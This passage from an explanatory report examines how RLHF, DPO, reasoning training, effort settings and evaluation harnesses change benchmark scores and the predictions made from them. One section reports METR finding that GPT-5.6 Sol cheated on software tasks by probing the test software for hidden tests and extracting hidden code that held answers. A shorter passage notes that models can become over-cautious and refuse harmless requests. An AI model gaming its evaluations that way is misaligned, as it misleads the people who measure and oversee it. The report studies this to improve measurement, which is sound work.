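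Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For any reward r, the model that maximises the quantity above is

π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β·ln(π*/π_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the loss on a pair becomes

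−ln σ(β·ln[π(preferred)/π_start(preferred)] − β·ln[π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)]).

In DPO, the drift penalty is implicit in the comparison with the starting model. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reports results similar to or better than PPO's, but leaves open whether the two methods generalise similarly to unfamiliar prompts. A correction estimated on models trained with PPO may therefore not fit models trained with DPO.

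### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several academic tests, and called the loss an alignment tax. They could recover most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last step, so that the model kept practising next-token prediction while it learned from rewards. The name InstructGPT normally refers to this second version. These are the results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples:

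| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a text) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

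No single correction for RLHF fits these results, because some scores fell while others rose, and a small change in the recipe removed an 18-point loss on SQuAD. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even raising the drift penalty to 100 times the default did not restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward.

The tax also varied with model size. With RLHF alone, SQuAD scores fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. DROP scores fell by 3.8, 3.0 and 7.5 points. Subtracting the smaller models' losses from the largest GPT-3's scores would therefore have given predictions that were too high. Mixing in pretraining text kept both scores within two points of GPT-3's at every size, so a forecaster could have ignored the tax on these two tests.

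That applies only when the prompt contains examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2, a loss of 12 points, compared with two when the prompt has examples.

### Answer format and refusals

Part of such a loss may come from how a chat model phrases its answers. DROP and SQuAD measure word overlap with a short reference answer. One DROP question asks which age group in a city is the second largest, and the reference is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44" is correct, but only three of its nine words (leaving out "the") are in the reference, so simple overlap scoring gives it 50% instead of 100%. Examples in the prompt show the model to keep its answers short, which would explain why they shrink the loss on DROP. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

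RLHF also affects how often a model declines to answer. One of the TruthfulQA prompts told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. With that instruction and some examples, the largest model trained by RLHF alone gave true answers 94% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 59% of the time. With the examples alone, both figures were about 75%. The scoring rule and one line of the prompt can therefore change the result by more than most differences between models.

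Developers also use RLHF to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that a model can become too cautious and refuse harmless ones. On a benchmark with questions about poisons or computer viruses, a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses questions it could have answered correctly will score lower than predicted.

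### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

A year after InstructGPT, OpenAI compared GPT-4's base and RLHF versions on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people, such as law and university admission tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the ability to pass exams comes mainly from pretraining.

The two versions probably scored alike partly because OpenAI's prompts contained solved problems with explanations, which gave the base model examples of the kind of answer expected. Similar averages can also hide gains on some exams and losses on others. Still, a difference of 0.3 points is good evidence that RLHF doesn't necessarily make predictions of average exam scores less accurate.

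TruthfulQA was again an exception. The GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher on it than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, but scored much higher after RLHF. A forecaster who relied on the relation between exam and TruthfulQA scores in base models would therefore have predicted far too low a TruthfulQA score for the finished GPT-4.

#### Calibration

RLHF made GPT-4 worse at estimating how likely its answers were to be right. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the questions where it gives its chosen answer an 80% probability. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but OpenAI reports that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

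Post-training can make a model more confident in its answers without changing its score, since a multiple-choice test counts only which answer has the highest probability. But the added confidence does change the loss. Suppose a base model answers questions with two options, always gives its chosen answer a probability of 60%, and is right 60% of the time. Its average loss on the correct answers is 0.67. If post-training raises the probability of every chosen answer to 90% and the choices stay the same, accuracy is still 60% but the loss rises to 0.98. A curve that converts loss into accuracy would then predict a lower score, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

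Chat models may still be able to express their confidence in another form. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) asked them to state it in words or numbers. GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its answer-token probabilities, even after a standard statistical correction of those.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) seems more favourable to token probabilities. On medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This compares two generations of model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF on either.

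### Text compression in base and chat models

The effect on loss matters because loss on ordinary text can predict base models' benchmark scores very well. Loss is often measured in bits per character, which is the total loss on a text divided by its length. This also measures compression, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that bits per character correlated strongly with scores on HellaSwag (−0.88), TriviaQA (−0.95) and MMLU (−0.89). The correlations are negative because fewer bits go with higher scores.

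In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated such correlations separately for 18 base models and 15 chat models. They used recent text because the models were less likely to have seen it in training.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −0.66 | −0.57 |
| MMLU | −0.61 | −0.22 |
| ARC (school science) | −0.46 | +0.34 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.40 | +0.22 |
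| WinoGrande (commonsense) | −0.56 | +0.57 |
| LongBench (long documents) | −0.04 | −0.65 |

For most of the tests, how well a model compressed text was useful for predicting the scores of base models, but poor or misleading for chat models. On WinoGrande, chat models that were worse at predicting ordinary text tended to score higher.

With so few models, some of these differences could be due to chance. Assuming the models are independent, the 95% interval for the MMLU correlation is about −0.84 to −0.20 for base models and −0.66 to +0.33 for chat models, so the intervals overlap widely. The difference on WinoGrande is much harder to attribute to chance. The chat models also aren't simply the 18 base models after further training, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

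The same data include six pairs of models that avoid that problem, each made up of a base model and its own chat version. On BBC news text, every chat version needed more bits per character than its base model, with increases ranging from 4% for Yi-6B to 16% for Llama 2 7B. Baichuan2-13B and Qwen-7B, which came out in the same month, had almost equal values as base models (0.439 and 0.441), but their chat versions had values of 0.495 and 0.466. Because chat training raises the value by different amounts in different models, a forecaster can't correct the predictor by subtracting a constant.

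The fine-tuning experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also found that loss predicted performance better for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. But not every chat model has had RLHF, so the weaker prediction can only be attributed to post-training in general, and it's unclear how much RLHF adds.

LongBench is the exception. Among chat models, the correlation between compression and LongBench scores strengthened from almost zero to −0.68 as the text used to measure compression became longer. Among base models, it was close to zero for all but the shortest texts. This may be because base models often fail to follow the instructions in a long prompt, so their scores partly reflect that failure rather than how well they understand the document.

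### Human preference is a separate target

RLHF optimizes for human approval, which forecasters sometimes want to predict directly. The best-known public measure is Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that A beats B is σ(θ_A − θ_B). The reward model uses the same formula, but with a score for each answer instead of each model. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

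Preference ratings and scores on fixed-answer benchmarks can rank models in opposite orders. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On HellaSwag, with examples in the prompt, the smaller model scored 56% and GPT-3 scored 79%. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF raised the largest model's SQuAD score by 18 points but made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

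One reason is that people use chat models for different tasks than the tests measure. About 18% of the requests from OpenAI's customers were for classification or question answering, while 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

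Voters also see the whole answer, including its length, tone and layout, while a multiple-choice test records one letter. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but voters like one model's longer answers enough to raise its log-odds of winning by 0.4. That model will win about 60% of the votes between them and be rated about 70 points higher. In 2024 Chatbot Arena began to publish rankings that adjust for length and formatting, which removes some of this effect. The adjustment can't fully separate style from quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete.

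#### Choosing among private variants

Developers can also raise a rating by choosing which variant's score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred, with Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries. In a simulation, choosing the best of 10 variants raised the score by about 100 points. Testing several variants also gave an advantage in experiments on the live site, even when the variants were identical or nearly identical.

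Chance can explain only part of a 100-point gain. If 10 scores follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. With 1,000 votes per variant against equally strong opponents, voting noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points. Choosing the best of 10 identical models would then add about 17 points, and new votes would gradually remove that gain. A larger gain requires real differences between the variants, and it lasts only if the developer releases the variant that won.

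In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked far lower when the site tested it. The site's operator said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as the operator expected, and changed its rules. In reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the operator denied treating developers unfairly. It said that it invited all developers to submit models, and that the process was not unfair just because one chose to submit more tests than another.

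That reply addresses access to the site but not the statistical problem. A rating chosen from 10 attempts is not comparable with a rating from one, and a forecaster who doesn't know the number of attempts can't correct for the difference.

### Predicting human ratings from benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks also seem to predict human ratings well. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with human ratings of the four Llama 2 Chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters). More than 2,000 paid annotators compared these models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 in about 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations.

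Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human ratings. However, ratings for safety and for resistance to adversarial prompts tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into unsafe answers, or that the safety tests may be poor. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering showed no clear relation to most benchmarks.

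They then fitted a linear regression to three of the models, used it to predict the human ratings of the fourth, and repeated this for each model in turn. Most predictions came close to the actual ratings. But Schaeffer and colleagues warn that four models are very few. These four also differ in size, so almost any two quantities that improve with size will correlate strongly across them. The analysis also found exactly three underlying dimensions in the correlations, but that is the most that correlations calculated from four models can have, so it is not a discovery about human preferences.

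All four models also went through similar post-training, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when RLHF itself changes. This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with InstructGPT. Larger models within one family do better on tests and people like them more, but when post-training differs, people can prefer a smaller model that scores lower on tests.

### Which predictors RLHF disturbs

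RLHF most reduces the accuracy of benchmark predictions that use a chat model's own loss or token probabilities. If the developer has also released the base model, forecasters can avoid this problem by using the base model's loss, which later training doesn't affect. For closed models, outsiders usually can't measure the loss of either model.

Curves that predict multiple-choice exam scores from compute seem to hold almost unchanged after RLHF, at least when the prompt shows the model how to answer. The main evidence is one comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF, supported by the small drops in InstructGPT's benchmark scores once OpenAI mixed pretraining text into its RLHF training. Curves that predict truthfulness, refusals or human preference from compute don't carry over from base models to chat models, because a final stage of training that uses little compute can change these scores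 more than a large increase in pretraining compute can.

Predictions from one benchmark to another are safer if every model in the data is a chat model, because the fitted relation then includes the usual effects of RLHF. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto predicted GPT-4's agentic scores this way, from weaker instruction-tuned models. Mixing base and chat models is riskier, as GPT-4's exam and TruthfulQA scores show. Human ratings are the hardest to predict from benchmarks, and success within one model family is weak evidence of success across developers.

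## Reasoning training and compute spent at answer time

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. The program marks each answer right or wrong, whereas RLHF needs a reward model to estimate which answer people would prefer. Reasoning training can raise some benchmark scores much more than others. Models trained this way also tend to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their scores depend on how much computation they use for each answer.

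### How a model learns from checked answers

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* to train two models on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 16,384 tokens to each of 512 problems. A program gave each answer a reward r of 1 if the final result was correct and 0 if it wasn't. One experiment added programming problems, for which the reward was the share of ten tests that the model's code passed.

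GRPO then compares the answers to the same problem. In its standard form, answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely, but limits how far a single update can go. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

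The program checks only the final result, so the model can write at any length before giving it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its short attempts and 40% of its long ones, where it checks its work. The long attempts get higher rewards on average, so training makes them more common, along with the words that introduce a check or a new idea. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics shifted the probabilities of connecting words such as "But" and "So".

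Reasoning training lengthened answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but it can also shorten them. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on 100 difficult mathematics problems, and separately on code, shortened the average answer to new problems of the same kind. If a model already writes long answers, training may mostly remove unnecessary steps. A forecaster therefore can't infer the length of a model's answers just from knowing that it had reasoning training.

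### One model, many scores

A model with N parameters uses about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) to write each token. A model with 14 billion parameters therefore uses about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs on a 500-token answer and 4.6 × 10¹⁴ on a 16,384-token answer, or 33 times as many. Its training compute, C ≈ 6ND, is the same in both cases, so a curve based on training compute predicts the same score for both.

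Many developers offer an effort setting that lets users choose how much a model reasons. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at several settings on ARC-AGI-3. This test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 17.5% at low effort and 54.8% at high effort with the same test software, a difference of 1.7 logits. On the hypothetical curve that rises 1.5 logits for every tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 15 times as much pretraining compute for the same gain.

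However, the effort setting is a poor measure of compute. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. The whole test cost $38,166 at low effort, $40,705 at high effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, where Astra scored 62.7%. More reasoning per move may have cost less overall because a model that works out a game quickly needs fewer moves.

#### Several attempts at the same problem

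Another way to spend compute is to let the model try a problem several times. Pass@N is the share of problems that it solves at least once in N attempts. If the probability of success on one attempt is R, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − R)^N,

and Pass@N is the average of this over all problems. A problem with R = 0.1% adds almost nothing to the score for one attempt, but the model has a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts.

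Cheng and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
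| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

On AIME 2024, the trained model led the base model by 18 points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 7 points with 1,024. That deficit is weak evidence that training narrowed what the model can solve, because it amounts to only two of the 30 problems. The base model solved one of them in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in just one. It is much clearer that the trained model's lead disappeared. On BoxNet, the trained model stayed ahead throughout, so more attempts don't always favour the base model.

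These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. They are most relevant to tasks such as programming, where users can run tests on each attempt. They mean little on multiple-choice tests, since random guessing among four options would get about 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts.

### Compute spent on reasoning training

Besides pretraining and answer-time compute, a forecaster has to consider how much compute the developer spent on reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the scores during this stage. One flattens at a ceiling A:

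R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, R₀ is the base model's score, C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway to the ceiling, and B controls the shape of the curve. The other curve is a straight line in the logarithm of C, with no ceiling. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the total compute.

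A straight line and a curve with a ceiling both predicted mathematics scores and the average over five benchmarks well, but were less reliable for programming and planning. The straight line was more accurate for the model trained only on mathematics, while the curve with a ceiling was more accurate for a model trained on mathematics and code, whose progress slowed. The two were often nearly identical over the first 200 steps, so the early data couldn't be used to tell which would predict better.

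The slopes also differed. On AIME 2024, each doubling of compute added about 3.9 points for the model trained on mathematics and 6.6 points for the one trained on both subjects. Both models started from the same base model, so pretraining compute can't account for the difference.

### Scores outside mathematics

Huan and colleagues tested whether models that get better at mathematics also get better at other tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same 47,000 or so mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate full solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written and that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), it wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct answers. Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same base model and nearly the same data. The table gives Huan and colleagues'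 scores under 2025 and Cheng and colleagues' under 2026.

| Test | 2025 base | 2025 SFT | 2025 RL | 2026 base | 2026 SFT | 2026 RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
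| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| HEAD-QA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 |

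In both experiments, RL improved science, programming and planning scores, while SFT sharply lowered programming and instruction-following scores. But Huan and colleagues' RL model improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, whereas Cheng and colleagues' got worse at following instructions and spotting false claims. RL also raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, to 55.7 in one experiment but only 33.1 in the other, although the settings were similar and the lower-scoring model trained for more steps.

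Some of the apparent gains and losses come from how the models present their answers. HaluEval questions require a "Yes" or "No", so a model that guessed at random would get about half of them right. The SFT model's score of 0 therefore suggests that it didn't answer in the required form, not that it had lost the knowledge. On ACPBench, the two groups measured 10.7 and 54.3 for the same base model, before either had trained it. The difference must come from the test conditions, and the gain from RL is either 55 points or 12 depending on which baseline is used.

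#### A single number for transfer

Differences like this can dominate a summary of the results. Huan and colleagues calculate a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on a group of other tests, divided by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplied by 100. The relative gain on one test is

(new score − base score) / base score.

The RL model's index was 79.6 on the four other reasoning tests. Recalculating it from the rounded scores gives about 84, or about 14 with the later base score of 54.3 on ACPBench. On the four tests that need little reasoning, the index was 29.3, but it would be about 5 without CoQA, where the base model had scored only 10.0.

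The index is more useful for telling whether scores rose or fell than by how much. Huan and colleagues also calculated it for 15 other models, most of them from other developers. On the tests that need little reasoning, it was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8. These models differ in much more than the training method, but the results agree with the controlled experiment. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) likewise found that RL on mathematics maintained or slightly improved two small Qwen models' scores on a test of logical reasoning and one of programming.

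#### The same training can help one model and harm another

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been through post-training. RL on the same problems raised its MATH500 score by only 2 points. Of 14 tests outside mathematics, Gemma improved on 4 and Qwen on 8, and each got worse on the rest. On a test of software tool use, Gemma's score rose from 43.3 to 52.6, while Qwen's fell from 30.9 to 22.7. In one failure, Qwen made the correct tool call, then generated made-up further exchanges and repeated the call, which made its answer wrong.

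They explain these differences with a simplified model in which a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more likely, and the change carries over to similar-looking problems. With one training problem and two strategies, their result reduces to

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c,

where c measures how much the new problem resembles the training problem. Suppose training multiplies the odds of choosing strategy A by 9, and c is 0.5. On the new problem, the odds then triple. If the model chose A 20% of the time before, it now chooses A 43% of the time. This helps if A works on the new problem. If only B works, the chance of choosing a suitable strategy falls from 80% to 57%.

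Some direct evidence supports this. Cheng and colleagues used another language model to classify the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or they may have been rare in the base model, and 16 answers are too few to tell which.

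### Do mathematics scores still predict other scores?

Cheng and colleagues' Qwen models show that mathematics scores can be a poor guide to scores in other areas. After SFT and RL, the two models had almost the same MATH500 score, 87.7 and 87.4, but they scored 18.8 and 35.3 in programming, 22.0 and 59.6 in following instructions, and 56.1 and 47.3 in science. No formula that uses only the MATH500 score could predict these other scores correctly for both models. Their AIME 2024 scores do differ, but the model with the higher AIME score is much worse at programming, so a formula that assumes better mathematics means better programming would rank the two in the wrong order.

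Both experiments used only mathematics for most of their training. This makes them a severe test, because developers of commercial models usually train for many skills at once. In their table of public scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a reasoning model's score can be easier to predict from its other benchmark scores than a non-reasoning model's, but this comparison doesn't show that reasoning training is the cause.

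One possible explanation is that reasoning models have become more alike. *CGBench* (2025) compared models' answers on one narrow task in clinical genetics. Most pairs of models gave the same answer on about 40% to 60% of examples, but the reasoning models agreed with one another much more often. The agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes, which would still make scores more predictable, at least until a developer trained a model that made different ones.

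Forecasters may also be able to estimate how much reasoning training will raise scores on a benchmark from how much its problems depend on reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models without letting them write out their reasoning, and found that they tended to do worse on problems for which reasoning models used more tokens. Reasoning training should therefore help most on benchmarks with many such problems, a difference that a predictor would leave out if it added the same gain to every benchmark.

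### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on the same games with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long histories so the model can keep using earlier work.

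| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second. The second harness was also cheaper at every setting. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved under both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the second harness.

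No constant correction can convert one column into the other, because the gap between them is 80 points at low effort and 36 at the maximum. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points under the Standard harness but makes almost no difference under the Provider Adapter. The effect of the harness also varies between models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a similar change tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 62.7% could not triple, since that would give 188%.

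Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. The gain is still very large, but a forecaster who fitted a trend to the mixed figures would attribute the effect of the harness to the model.

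ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, while results from the Provider Adapter are closer to what a customer could achieve with the developer's own tools. A forecast could reasonably target either, as long as the earlier scores it is based on came from the same kind of harness.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

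A model's score can also depend on what evaluators count as a success. METR, which tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some cases the model exploited the test software to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

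| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting values a robust measurement.

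The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few very long tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. One can see the effect with a simple curve,

P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. Suppose that β is 0.6 and that a forecaster estimates h only from five tasks of 16 hours each. If the model solves two of them, h is about 8 hours. If it solves four, h is about 161 hours. METR's real estimate uses many shorter tasks as well, but those tell it little about where a strong model begins to fail.

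Reasoning training may encourage cheating, since it rewards whatever passes the check, including exploits the developer failed to notice. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the rate of cheating will stay the same in the next model or under a different harness.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and predictions from these were more informative in this case than the direct measurement.

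### What a predictor needs to record

A table of these results needs a separate row for each combination of model and test conditions, rather than one row per model. The effort label alone doesn't describe the conditions well enough, so the table should also include the number of tokens per answer, the cost, and any limit on length to show how much computation the model used. If the model made several attempts, the table should also give the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the final answer.

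The most useful details about the harness are which tools the model had and what information it could keep between steps. A forecaster also needs some models tested at several effort levels under each harness. If Astra had been tested at only one effort level per harness, the data would not show that effort and harness interact.

Evaluators should report the outcome of each task and any sign of cheating. Forecasters can then score old and new models under the same rule for handling cheating, or calculate scores under several rules, which they can't do from the final percentage or time horizon alone.

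Zeng and Papailiopoulos record many of these conditions, including the reasoning mode, effort, sampling settings, harness, judge and tools. They then keep one main configuration per model, usually the one its developer emphasises, because near-duplicate rows would make prediction look too easy. This suits their aim of filling gaps in published results, but a forecaster predicting how a score changes with answer-time compute would have to keep the other configurations and hide all of a model's rows together when testing the predictor.

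## Which predictions held up on later models

Researchers have tested predictions based on training compute, other benchmarks and release dates against the scores of models newer than those used for fitting. Curves for the best score at each level of compute stayed accurate from one quarter to the next on four of six benchmarks. Predictions from other benchmarks were typically off by about six points when five of a new model's scores were known. Forecasts from release dates were fairly accurate over a few months, but one for January 2026 was somewhat too high for elaborate agents and much too low for simple ones.

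### Training compute and the best attainable score

Zhang and colleagues fit sigmoid curves to the 0.98 quantile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. Among post-trained models with the same pretraining compute, 98% should score at or below the curve.

They fit the curve with the pinball loss. For a model with score y at a point where the curve has height q, the loss is

0.98·(y − q) if the model is above the curve, and 0.02·(q − y) if it is below.

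A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.098 to the total, while one 10 points below adds 0.002. Each model above the curve therefore pulls it up 49 times as hard as each one below pulls it down, and the two sides balance when about 2 models in 100 are above. The actual fit minimises a slightly smoothed version of this total, which is easier to minimise.

Fitting a curve to the highest scores would be simpler but less reliable. The highest score tends to rise as people submit more models, even if training methods haven't improved. A single odd model can also set the maximum. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Level 5, while the next best versions of the same base model scored 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but an improvement that anyone could use would normally appear in several models.

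#### Tests one quarter ahead

The scores come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran thousands of open models through six benchmarks with the same software until March 2025. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next, which gave three tests. They left out newer models whose compute fell outside the range of the earlier period, so they never had to extrapolate in compute.

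The coverage error is the share of newer models at or below the curve, minus 98%. A negative value means that more models beat the curve than intended. Zhang and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a flat line that ignores compute, with a separate constant for each range of compute, and with a more flexible rising curve. These are averages over the six benchmarks and three tests:

| Type of curve | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
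|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 4.1 points | 3.6 points | 0.0062 |
| Constant for each range | 1.7 points | 2.8 points | 0.0050 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.0049 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 points | 2.2 points | 0.0049 |

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the sigmoid's coverage error stayed within 2 points and its pinball loss stayed stable. The main exception was MATH Level 5, followed by IFEval, which tests instruction following. In the earliest of the three tests, too many newer models beat the curve on these two benchmarks. The largest errors occurred in a few ranges of medium to high compute.

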